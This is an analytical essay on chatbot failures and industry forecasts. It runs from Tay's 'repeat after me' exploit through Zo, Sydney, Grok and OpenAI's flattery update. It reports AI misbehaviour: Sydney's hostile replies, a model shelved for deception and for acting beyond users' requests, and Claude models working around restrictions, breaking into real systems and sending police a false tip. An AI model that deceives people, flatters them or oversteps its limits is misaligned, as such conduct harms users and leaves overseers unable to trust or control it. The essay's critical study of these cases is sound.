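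The published examples don't show that Tay learned from its abusers, because none of them traces a phrase from a user's message to a later tweet sent to somebody else. Microsoft's slogan that Tay got smarter "the more you chat" is also weak evidence, because in the same sentence Microsoft promised a more personalised experience. A bot could remember what one user likes without ever using that user's words with anyone else. Live learning may well have contributed, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for "repeat after me".

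Tay also had prepared answers for some sensitive subjects. New America mentions one about Eric Garner, who died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold in 2014. Microsoft seems to have added one about Gamergate during the day. The Washington Post shows Tay first giving a Gamergate supporter a vaguely sympathetic reply, and later answering questions about Gamergate with near-identical statements that it "sux" and that all genders are equal. The Post took this as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in. If so, they could add a rule within hours, but "repeat after me" apparently kept working.

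Neff and Nagy cite reports that people on 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, exchanged screenshots and explained how to make Tay repeat things. Lee's phrase "coordinated attack" is fair for the part of the day after the instructions appeared, but it doesn't cover the reporter's conversation about pop music. It also makes the method sound more sophisticated than it was, since anyone who had seen the three words could use them.

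### What Microsoft never disclosed

Lee wrote that the attackers had exploited "a vulnerability" and that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", but he did not say what either was. Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) called it "near-impossible" to determine exactly what had gone wrong.

On 25 March, Microsoft still hoped to relaunch Tay, so it had good reason not to disclose the flaw before fixing it, since doing so would help attackers. That reason no longer applied when Tay did not return, but Microsoft still did not identify the flaw. It also did not publish the training data, the messages that had prompted the deleted tweets, or an account of how the filters worked and who was watching the bot.

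These gaps matter because each suspected cause calls for a different repair. A programmer can delete a "repeat after me" command in minutes. If Tay learned from abusive users, Microsoft needed to stop it from learning live or screen what it learned. If the fault lay in the original data, Microsoft had to clean the data and retrain the bot. Another company planning a chatbot could not tell from Lee's apology which cause to guard against. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) raises the related legal difficulty of deciding who is to blame for an AI system's behaviour when its workings are secret and outsiders cannot reconstruct them.

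Several commentators thought a better filter would have been enough. The AI expert Azeem Azhar suggested that Tay should have refused to respond to words like "Holocaust" and "genocide". This would have stopped many of the worst tweets, whatever their cause. But a filter that checked only Tay's replies would have allowed "it was made up", which is offensive only as an answer to a question about the Holocaust. The filter has to check the user's message too, as Tay's rule about Eric Garner presumably did. Somebody also has to think of every blocked topic in advance, just as with a florist bot's list of intents.

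### Why Microsoft expected Tay to succeed

XiaoIce, which Microsoft had launched in China in 2014, gave the company reason for confidence. Lee put its audience at 40 million people, while Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users, though the two figures may count different things. XiaoIce chatted on the social network Weibo and WeChat, told ghost stories, recited poetry and identified dog breeds in photographs. Its developers said its stored conversations covered 51% of common human conversation. People confided in it after losing a job or a partner, and some told it that they loved it.

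Lee wrote that this success made Microsoft wonder whether such a bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". The team built filters, ran user studies with "diverse user groups" and stress-tested Tay under various conditions, all of which Lee said was meant to make interacting with Tay "a positive experience".

Tests of that kind show how a bot behaves with people who want to enjoy it. Microsoft did not publish how many messages its testers sent, but suppose they sent 10,000 and saw no offensive reply. They could be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 replies would be offensive. Even if everyone on Twitter had been as friendly as the testers, Tay's 96,000 tweets could still have included nearly 30 offensive ones at that rate.

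A failure rate measured in testing is almost meaningless against hostile users, because they choose what to send. A tester might never think of typing "repeat after me" followed by a slur, but once one hostile user had found that it worked, thousands of others could repeat it. Microsoft therefore needed testers who were trying to make Tay misbehave. It may have had some, since Lee said the team had prepared for "many types of abuses", but if so, they missed a command that strangers found within a day.

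Microsoft had plenty of warning about how people treat bots, and about Twitter. Neff and Nagy cite research from 2001 in which people tended to dominate chatbots, insult them and assume they were stupid. In 2015 the website Gawker got a Coca-Cola bot on Twitter to post lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and Fortune recalled the prank when Tay failed. Harassment on Twitter was also a well-known problem by then.

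XiaoIce's record did not resolve these worries because its users lived under different rules. Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us* quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who suggested that Chinese censorship may have protected the bot. Censors deleted forbidden messages, and people who wrote them risked losing their accounts. Bright wrote that nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre because censors would delete the messages.

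Bright offered this as an intuition, and there is at least one other explanation. Neff and Nagy point out that the Chinese networks were less public. Someone who coaxed XiaoIce into an ugly remark in a private WeChat chat was the only one to see it, whereas people who corrupted Tay on Twitter were rewarded with an audience. The two bots also differed in language, character and data, so comparing them can't show how much censorship mattered. XiaoIce also went offline in 2017 after a political faux pas, and then avoided questions containing sensitive terms.

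### Was ignorance an excuse?

*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) makes the fullest case against Microsoft. It begins by distinguishing ordinary software from learning software. A company tests an ordinary program before releasing it, and the code then stays the same until the company changes it. When the program fails, someone can usually trace the error to the code. Learning software, as the paper defines it, changes its own program in response to its interactions. Testers have therefore never seen the version that users will meet a day later, and the developers may not be able to explain what it does.

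Miller and colleagues argue that Tay's misbehavior was foreseeable. In their view, developers who know that their program will behave unpredictably should expect it to misbehave, even if they can't say how, and should limit the possible damage before they release it. "Ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse," they write. They had made much the same argument in 2008, eight years before Tay's release.

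They want developers to begin with volunteers in a controlled setting, test for longer, state openly what they don't know, and submit their work to something like the boards that review university experiments on people. Their safer example is Candid, a social media app. Its software also learned from what people wrote, but only to judge whether a post was too negative to publish. A mistake affected one person's post, and the software did not address the public.

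The argument is sound for software that learns, but the best-documented part of Tay's failure, the "repeat after me" command, did not depend on learning. The command worked the same way from the start, and a tester could have found it by typing those three words. This makes Microsoft's position worse, because the company can't blame the command on the unpredictability of learning software. The loop of 30 March was also an ordinary programming fault.

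Miller and colleagues also argue that human monitoring would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public. This could be true only if people had checked each tweet before it appeared. At 100 tweets a minute and ten seconds per tweet, this would have taken about 17 people at a time, and more in busy hours. Facebook already had a few dozen trainers checking M's replies, so Microsoft could surely have managed it for a day or two. Checking every tweet would not have worked for long, however. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) explains that companies develop chatbots because people can't hold so many personal conversations themselves. Microsoft could also have admitted a few hundred users first, as Facebook did with M.

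### The case for learning in public

Lee had already made the opposing case in his apology. He wrote that AI systems are shaped by both good and bad interactions with people, and that no company can foresee every misuse without first making some mistakes. He concluded that developers had to keep improving a system with many people, "often in public forums".

He was right that a few developers will not think of everything a hostile crowd will try. But Microsoft could have let thousands of people attack Tay in private chats, then retrained the bot after staff had reviewed the results. This test would have been somewhat less realistic, because an attacker with no audience has less reason to try. It would also have spared people like Quinn, who received abuse from Microsoft's bot without having agreed to take part in an experiment.

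Lee added that companies must improve their systems "without offending people in the process", which Tay failed to do. When a company learns from its mistakes in public, other developers benefit only if it explains those mistakes, and Microsoft did not share its diagnosis of Tay's failure.

In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI ethicist Bryson (2016) wrote that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", because Tay fell short of the state of the art, but she approved of the company taking responsibility in its apology. She contrasted Microsoft with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots, who had told a conference that anyone who held him responsible for his bots didn't understand agency.

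### Did Tay's users share the blame?

Neff and Nagy's study is also about agency, the capacity to act. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. Some people saw Tay as a victim that Twitter's users had corrupted. Others saw it as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The first group attributed nearly all the agency to people, and the second attributed it to the technology.

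Neff and Nagy think both views are incomplete and propose the term "symbiotic agency". They build on the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, in which people get things done through others. Someone could use Tay to broadcast a slur to its followers, but what he could do depended on the features Microsoft had built and on what he imagined a chatbot was for. In this view, Tay's tweets came from designers, code, users and Twitter together.

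This is a good description of how the tweets came about, and it helps explain why similar technology had such different results in China, but it doesn't settle who should have prevented them. Several people contributed to the harm, but only Microsoft could have removed the command, delayed the launch or chosen a different platform. Neff and Nagy quote the designer Caroline Sinders as saying that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw". Microsoft is to blame for that avoidable weakness, and the users who typed the slurs are still responsible for typing them.

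The 1,000 tweets that Neff and Nagy studied show what people believed about Tay. They can't show how the bot worked, and Neff and Nagy say that this was not their aim. Many people believed that Tay reflected society, which is doubtful if much of its worst output was text that a small group had asked it to repeat.

### Did Tay slow the bot wave?

Tay embarrassed Microsoft. NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter* called the bot's accidental return a setback in the company's race with Google and Facebook. GeekWire's *Microsoft’s racist chatbot, Tay, makes MIT’s annual worst-tech list* (2016) reported that Tay appeared on a year-end list of 2016's biggest technology failures, along with the fire-prone Samsung Galaxy Note 7.

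Microsoft, Kik and Facebook still went ahead with their bot launches within three weeks of Tay's release, despite its failure. This is weak evidence that Tay had no influence, because the companies had been preparing for months. Developers also kept making Messenger bots in growing numbers long after Tay had gone, which is stronger evidence.

A florist also had little reason to fear a similar disaster. The developer of a typical shopping bot wrote all its replies in advance, so strangers could not make it say anything else, and it answered each customer in a private conversation. Reviewers and users complained about Messenger bots' slow answers and misunderstandings, which were unrelated to Tay.

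Tay may have put companies off bots that composed their own replies. Any such effect would be hard to detect, because businesses already had a good reason to avoid these bots, which could confirm orders that nobody had placed. Microsoft itself kept working on companion bots and released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016.

Tay also could not have turned most potential customers against bots. Eight months after Tay made headlines around the world, the Harris Poll found that most American adults still did not know what a chatbot was.

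## Did companies learn from Tay?

This section looks for changes that outsiders can check, because any company can say it has learned from a failure. A company has learned something if it changes how it designs its next bot or tests it before release, takes more care over whether and how widely to release it, or explains its next failure more fully, which also helps other companies. A change made after 2016 was not necessarily caused by Tay, especially outside Microsoft.

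### Zo, Microsoft's next bot

Microsoft released Zo in December 2016, less than nine months after Tay. Zo also had the persona of a young woman and used the technology behind XiaoIce. Microsoft put it on Kik first and planned to add Skype and Messenger later (Microsoft, 2016). Fortune (2016) found it unclear why the company had chosen only one app. Microsoft may have chosen Kik to avoid a repeat of Tay, since chats there were private and gave trolls no audience.

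Microsoft promised "strong checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Introduces Zo, Its New And Improved AI-Powered Chatbot To The World*. Grudin writes that these involved growing lists of insulting words and phrases, including disguised spellings and words that sound alike, as well as machine-learning filters and round-the-clock monitoring by staff. The staff quickly noticed attacks by organised groups of trolls but needed many hours to defeat them. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees.

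Zo lasted two and a half years and had over a million users, but its filters didn't catch everything. In July 2017, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent", even though Microsoft had programmed it to avoid religion and politics. The conversation had been about healthcare, so the reporter probably hadn't used a word that would trigger a filter. Microsoft said it had taken action to stop such answers.

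The filters also blocked a lot of harmless conversation. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes more than a year of testing Zo. Zo responded sympathetically to a message about sometimes getting bullied, but when the message mentioned getting bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It accepted a message about going to church on Sunday but dismissed one about a song played at a bar mitzvah. If the tester kept raising a blocked subject, Zo left the conversation.

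Microsoft might have accepted this because, after Tay, a single screenshot of an offensive reply could make headlines, whereas a teenager whom Zo had snubbed would probably just stop writing. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that 100,000 messages mention Islam and 5,000 of them are attempts to provoke the bot. A filter that blocks every mention stops all 5,000 but also turns away 95,000 harmless messages. A better filter that judges the whole sentence might wrongly block only 10% of the harmless messages, or 9,500, but if it caught 90% of the attacks, 500 would still get through.

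Microsoft relaxed some of the filters after Quartz asked about them, which suggests it could have done so earlier. It declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" was on the list.

Microsoft withdrew Zo from one app after another between March and September 2019. One reason, according to Grudin, was that Zo was expensive to maintain and earned no revenue, since few people would take shopping advice from a bot with such a quirky persona. Many users also left. Those who had talked to Zo for hours tended to tire of it soonest, perhaps because it retained nothing they had told it from one day to the next.

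Microsoft had clearly changed its design and released Zo more cautiously than Tay. It was no more open about how the bot worked.

### What Microsoft's executives said Tay had changed

Nadella spoke about Tay at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*. "We need to be able to in fact foresee these attacks," he said, according to Shepherd's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. He added that Tay had influenced Microsoft's design principles.

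Microsoft took years to turn its AI principles into rules. It had few internal procedures for governing AI before Tay, according to ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*. In 2017 it set up Aether, a advisory committee with members from across the company. ITPro dates the Office of Responsible AI, which could set and enforce policy, to 2018. Microsoft also published guidelines for bot developers that year, and VentureBeat reports that the company's own experiences shaped them. In 2020 most of Microsoft's AI policies were still being piloted, and the head of the office expected to extend them to the whole company in 2021, five years after Tay.

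Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was unusually frank about how the company had benefited from Tay. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) covers an interview in which he said the lesson had been to "get serious" about safety and ethics, not to avoid chatbots. He said staff were therefore less resistant when OpenAI offered Microsoft a much better model, because they knew which checks they would run. The procedures Microsoft adopted after Tay therefore helped it launch its next chatbot quickly. Executives have an obvious reason to present an embarrassing failure as a useful lesson, and the interview came out on 10 February 2023, three days after that launch.

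### Lee Luda, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Other companies also made mistakes after Tay. Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted about 750,000 users in three weeks. Some users tried to draw it into sexual conversations, and it made hateful remarks about lesbians, Black people and people with disabilities. Scatter Lab suspended it on 11 January 2021.

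Luda and its users behaved much as Tay and its users had, but Luda's replies came from data collected before the launch. It chose them from about 100 million sentences that young women had written in private chats on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. People had given their chats to another Scatter Lab app, which analysed their relationships, and few had realised that a chatbot might repeat their messages. Some of Luda's replies seemed to contain real names and addresses. South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103 million won, or about $93,000. After testing with volunteers, the company released a new version in October 2022 that used a model to compose its own sentences.

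Meta released BlenderBot 3, a much larger successor to Blender, in the United States in August 2022. Within days it had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. It also criticised Zuckerberg. Meta had expected trouble and required users to acknowledge, before they started, that the bot might say untrue or offensive things, and to agree not to provoke it deliberately.

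Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online and reported that users had flagged 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate. At that rate, about 100 of Tay's 96,000 tweets would have been offensive. The comparison favors BlenderBot 3 because people don't flag every bad reply, but Meta did publish a figure, which Microsoft never did for Tay. BlenderBot 3 also offended people one at a time in private chats, after they had read the warning.

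Galactica, which Meta released on 15 November 2022, failed differently. It was a language model for scientists, trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other documents. Meta advertised that it could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists soon got it to produce convincing nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space, and it attributed invented papers to real researchers. Meta took down the public demo after two days.

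Meta could have learned little from Tay about invented references. A 2015 Google chatbot that claimed to be both a lawyer and a doctor was a closer warning. Two weeks after Galactica closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made up references. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview for general conversation and warned users that it could be wrong, while Meta had offered Galactica for work in which a false reference is a serious fault. ChatGPT was also much more useful for other tasks.

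### Sydney

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft added a chat feature to its search engine, Bing, and began admitting people from a waiting list. The feature, formerly code-named Sydney, ran on an early version of GPT-4.

Microsoft had corrected the most obvious weakness in its testing of Tay. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), testers from Microsoft and OpenAI began trying to make GPT-4 produce harmful answers in the late summer of 2022, with no safeguards in place. Other specialists then attacked the finished product. Microsoft also had a program play users in simulated conversations, and GPT-4 checked these for harmful content using guidelines that people had refined. Filters examined users' messages and Bing's answers, and requiring users to sign in made it easier to act against abuse.

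Bing still behaved alarmingly within days. During a two-hour conversation it told Kevin Roose, a columnist for *The New York Times*, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published Bing's hidden instructions on Twitter, asked it what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his tweets and told him, "my rules are more important than not harming you".

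After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that Bing sometimes took on the user's tone. Microsoft then limited each session to five exchanges and made Bing end conversations about its feelings. Many users complained that this made it useless, and Microsoft later raised the limit to 30.

Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Peter Lee had defended public testing similarly after Tay, but the argument is less convincing for Bing. A tester can hold a two-hour conversation, and Microsoft knew that users would. One of Zo's conversations had run to 1,229 turns and lasted almost ten hours. Microsoft had probably thought of Bing as a search engine, and long sessions are unusual for search engines.

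A user in India had apparently also found the problem already. On 23 November 2022 he complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled what American users saw three months later. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020, though the employee who answered the complaint did not seem to know what Sydney was. If the complaint was genuine, public testing had exposed the problem 11 weeks before the launch, and Microsoft either failed to pass the warning on to the right people or launched in spite of it.

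Microsoft had nevertheless learned a lot since 2016. Bing's strange replies went to individual users admitted from a waiting list, not to a public feed, and the company could limit the damage within ten days without taking the product offline.

### Grok's sixteen hours

The failure that most resembled Tay's came from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which did not exist in 2016. Grok has an account on X (formerly Twitter) and answers people who mention it in their posts. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler".

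xAI published its explanation four days later. A change to the software around the model had added some old instructions to those that Grok received with every post. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. xAI had found these lines by testing versions of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour. They had been active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay had been online.

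xAI had ample warning from Tay about letting a bot reply automatically to strangers on Twitter, now X. Microsoft had also reported in 2023 that Bing's chatbot could adopt a user's tone, and xAI instructed Grok to do the same.

xAI had a more recent warning of its own. In May 2025 Grok had begun to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to its instructions. The company promised to publish the instructions, review changes to them more strictly and have staff monitor Grok around the clock. Less than two months later, another change to the instructions caused a worse failure. The monitoring may have shortened it, but it did not prevent hours of abusive posts.

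The incident did little harm to xAI. The company released its next model, Grok 4, the following day. Within a week, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, give false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Legal, policy and engineering staff at Meta had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them.

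Reuters also reported on a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose thinking had been impaired by a stroke. He had been chatting on Messenger with a version of Billie, the character Meta had launched with Kendall Jenner's face. The bot insisted it was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch the train and later died of his injuries.

Tay's designers failed to foresee what their bot would say, whereas Meta's staff foresaw romantic conversations with children and decided to permit them. More hostile testing would not have solved Meta's problem, because the rules allowed the chats a tester would have reported. The people who had approved the rules needed to change their minds, and they did so only after a reporter asked.

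### Did the later bots learn from their users?

Many people concluded from Tay that a company should not let a chatbot learn directly from strangers. Most later systems followed that advice, for practical reasons as well as for safety. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can use what a user has written in the current conversation, but this does not change its responses to other users.

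Some older bots were already limited in what they could learn from users. Lauren Kunze, who ran the company behind Mitsuku, told Quartz that the company's bots could remember details within one conversation, but that a human supervisor had to approve anything a bot would use with everyone. Groups from 4chan had tried to corrupt Mitsuku several times and failed.

Keeping the parameters fixed did not prevent the failures described here. Luda repeated its original data, and Galactica invented facts because it predicted plausible text. Sydney and Grok both imitated the tone of the messages they were answering, which requires no lasting learning beyond the conversation. Bing could also search the web and pick up what strangers had posted about it, as von Hagen found.

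Users can still influence a model, though more slowly, if the company trains the next version on their reactions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse obviously bad ideas. OpenAI had started to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the influence of the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the two answers earn

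$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.7(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.4(1-w) + 0.9w$$

With $w = 0.1$, the honest answer scores higher than the flattering one, 0.68 to 0.45. With $w = 0.5$, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60, so training pushes the model towards flattery. Ordinary users can spoil such a system without attacking it, by rewarding what they like to hear, and a filter for insults would not catch this.

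### Google holds back LaMDA

Google had a capable chatbot long before ChatGPT and chose not to release it. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public try Meena in 2020, but executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google showed Meena's successor, LaMDA, at a conference in May 2021 but let the public try only a few restricted demonstrations, starting in August 2022. Tay may have contributed to this caution, but Google also wanted to protect its profitable search engine's reputation for accuracy.

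Google lost some of its best people by waiting. De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, where users could chat with invented characters. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology and bring the two men back. That October, a mother sued both companies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of Character.AI's bots. This harm supports the view of Google's executives that such a product was not ready for everyone, though they were known to have worried about a different one.

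Google's restraint ended on 6 February 2023, when it announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared and one day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. Nadella told The Verge that he wanted to make Google "come out and show that they can dance". Bard then made a factual error in a demonstration, and Google's owner lost $100 billion in market value, as Mollman reported. The presentation was hurried, so rushing may be at least as much to blame for the loss as the caution people often cite.

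The longer-term harm to Google from waiting is harder to measure. OpenAI made "ChatGPT" the everyday name for AI chatbots, and Google had to catch up. But by October 2025 Google's chatbot, by then called Gemini, had 650 million monthly users. Waiting evidently did not ruin Google, which already had billions of customers and plenty of money, though a start-up that waited might not have survived.

The public gained little from Google's caution once ChatGPT was available. The AI expert Gary Marcus, quoted by Mollman, blamed Microsoft for "forcing Google to abandon their own caution". But ChatGPT had already put pressure on Google by then, so Microsoft was only part of the cause.

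### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had held back a model once before, in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the full version nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it lost few customers by waiting.

By 2026 OpenAI had far more to lose. On 18 August it announced that it was pausing some work on models because its upcoming model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Its main rival, Anthropic, had said days earlier that its safeguards were good enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both were preparing to go public.

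The pause did not delay GPT-6 Astra for long, and OpenAI released it on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI decided that stronger protections made the release acceptable.

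OpenAI made a different decision about the next version. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, but researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that it would also go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

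This is the clearest case of a company cancelling a launch because of a problem it found in its own tests. Microsoft's testers had missed Tay's weakness. OpenAI has published nothing linking its decision to Tay, and it had its own experience with flattery to learn from. It confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it, so outsiders can't tell how many other models companies have quietly dropped, or how many they have released despite similar concerns.

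Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier than holding back LaMDA. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI gave up an improvement for a month or two, while Google had stayed out of a new market for more than a year and a half.

### How companies explained their failures

Peter Lee's apology for Tay took responsibility but did not identify the flaw. Several later accounts told outsiders much more.

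| Failure | When the company explained it | Cause it gave | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Two days after release | An unnamed "vulnerability" | Took the bot offline |
| Bing chat, 2023 | About a week after release | Long sessions, and copying users' tone | Limited the length of sessions |
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Four days after release, and more fully after a week | Training on users' ratings | Withdrew the update and changed its release tests |
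| Grok, July 2025 | Four days after the posts | Instructions that it quoted | Removed the instructions |
| Claude's actions on real websites, 2026 | October, including an incident in July | Models worked around restrictions | Suspended live internet access in internal evaluations |

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI's second account of the flattery, is the most useful of these to another developer because it explains the decision to release as well as the fault. The automatic tests had looked good and users in a trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It had no test for flattery at the time, and promised to add one and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra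 16 months later is at least consistent with that promise.

xAI was more precise than Microsoft had been about the technical cause. By quoting the instructions, it let others check whether their own bots had similar ones. But it did not explain why the stricter reviews it had promised in May had failed to catch the change, which would have been more useful for judging whether the same thing could happen again.

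Anthropic's accounts concern its Claude models during tests and internal use, so they are not quite comparable to a public chatbot's failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic blamed the models' behavior as well as the configuration error, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

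*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October, describes further actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case from July, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

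OpenAI published a short account of the flattery within days and a longer one the following week, which gave the people affected an early explanation and the company more time to find out what had happened. Microsoft could have done the same for Tay, but it never followed Lee's apology with a fuller account.

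## How wrong were the forecasts about chatbots?

Like the companies that opened their apps to bots in 2016, consultants and technologists expected too much. They forecast how far bots would spread and by when, and most of their deadlines have now passed.

In the best-known forecast, Messina wrote in January 2016 that people would be talking to companies in messaging apps "before year's end" and would "find it normal". That December, the retail marketer Dom Burch compared this with his own experience in The Drum's *The inevitable march of the chatbots into conversational commerce* (2016). He used WhatsApp, Slack and Messenger constantly but could recall hardly any dealings with brands in them. In *Conversational Commerce*, Chatterjee asked whether 2017 would "finally" be the year of the chatbot.

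Messina predicted that people would talk with companies as well as with their bots, so chats with human employees also count towards his forecast. But people and businesses exchanged only about one message per Messenger user in April 2016, and a year later the figure was below two.

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, made several of the boldest numerical forecasts. Grudin quotes some and calls them "hopelessly exaggerated". Gartner's own later surveys make it possible to check the forecasts more closely.

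| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oren Etzioni, AI researcher | November 2015 | In a year, M's software will not match a human concierge | Right |
| Chris Messina | January 2016 | By the end of 2016, people will find it normal to message companies | Wrong for most people. In November, about 78% of American adults did not know what chatbots were |
| William Meisel, speech-technology analyst | 2016 | Specialised assistants will bring in $623 billion by 2020, up from $7.9 billion in 2016 | Almost certainly far too high. Contact centres were expected to spend $1.99 billion on conversational AI in 2022 |
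| Forrester | October 2016 | Bots are not ready to replace apps or people | Right |
| Gartner | November 2016 | By 2020, 80% of new business applications will use chatbots | Almost certainly wrong. In 2019, 37% of customer-service leaders were using or testing bots |
| Gartner | 2017 | By 2022, chatbots will power 85% of customer-service interactions | Wrong. About 8% of customers had used one in their latest contact |
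| Gartner | October 2017 | By 2021, over half of enterprises will spend more on bots than on mobile apps | Very probably wrong |
| Gartner | February 2018 | By 2020, 25% of customer-service operations will use chatbots or virtual assistants | Probably right |

The customer-service forecast for 2022 was too high by a factor of ten. Gartner (2023) took the 8% from a survey that ended in February 2023, and only a quarter of those who had used a chatbot said they would use it again. Gartner (2022) estimated that AI automated 1.6% of contact-centre interactions, and expected this to reach one in ten by 2026. (The 85% forecast also circulated in another form, in which companies would manage 85% of customer interactions "without a human" by 2020. A contributor to Finextra called this "excessively high" at the time, though it was an easier target, since a customer who finds an answer on a website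 has also managed without a human.)

The spending forecast is harder to score without companies' budgets. Gartner (2022) found that 54% of 50 respondents had any kind of chatbot for customers early that year. If that was typical, nearly every company with a bot would have had to spend more on bots than on apps. With so few respondents, the true share could easily lie anywhere between 40% and 68%, so the survey makes the forecast unlikely without ruling it out. (Grudin dates this forecast to October 2016. The list of predictions that Gartner (2016) issued that month does not include it, but the one from Gartner (2017) a year later does.)

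Gartner forecast more accurately what companies would install. Gartner (2018) expected a quarter of customer-service operations to have integrated bots by 2020. Gartner (2019) found 37%, which suggests the forecast was about right, but the definitions differ. Gartner (2018) estimated that under 2% had integrated bots in 2017, yet the same announcement reported that more than half of organisations had already invested in them.

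These examples aren't a fair record of Gartner's accuracy, because Gartner makes so many predictions. *100 Data and Analytics Predictions Through 2021* (Laney and Jain, 2017) contains more than a hundred. One was that by 2019, over 10% of the IT staff hired for customer service would mostly write scripts for bots. Grudin picked a few forecasts that looked bad in 2023, but someone else could pick others that looked good. The October 2017 list, for example, also included a warning that AI's ability to make fake content would improve faster than its ability to detect it.

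### What the accurate forecasters reasoned from

Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Facebook's plan for M was sensible and could work for ordering flowers. But he was "very comfortable" predicting that a year later, even after hundreds of thousands of requests, the software would still fall short of a real concierge. M already had some of a concierge's abilities and would gain more from further examples, but the job was open-ended and nuanced.

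Etzioni therefore considered both how well M handled the requests it had seen and the range of requests it would have to handle. When the same reporter suggested that M would come to know its users well, Etzioni replied that even Amazon's and Netflix's recommendations were often far off.

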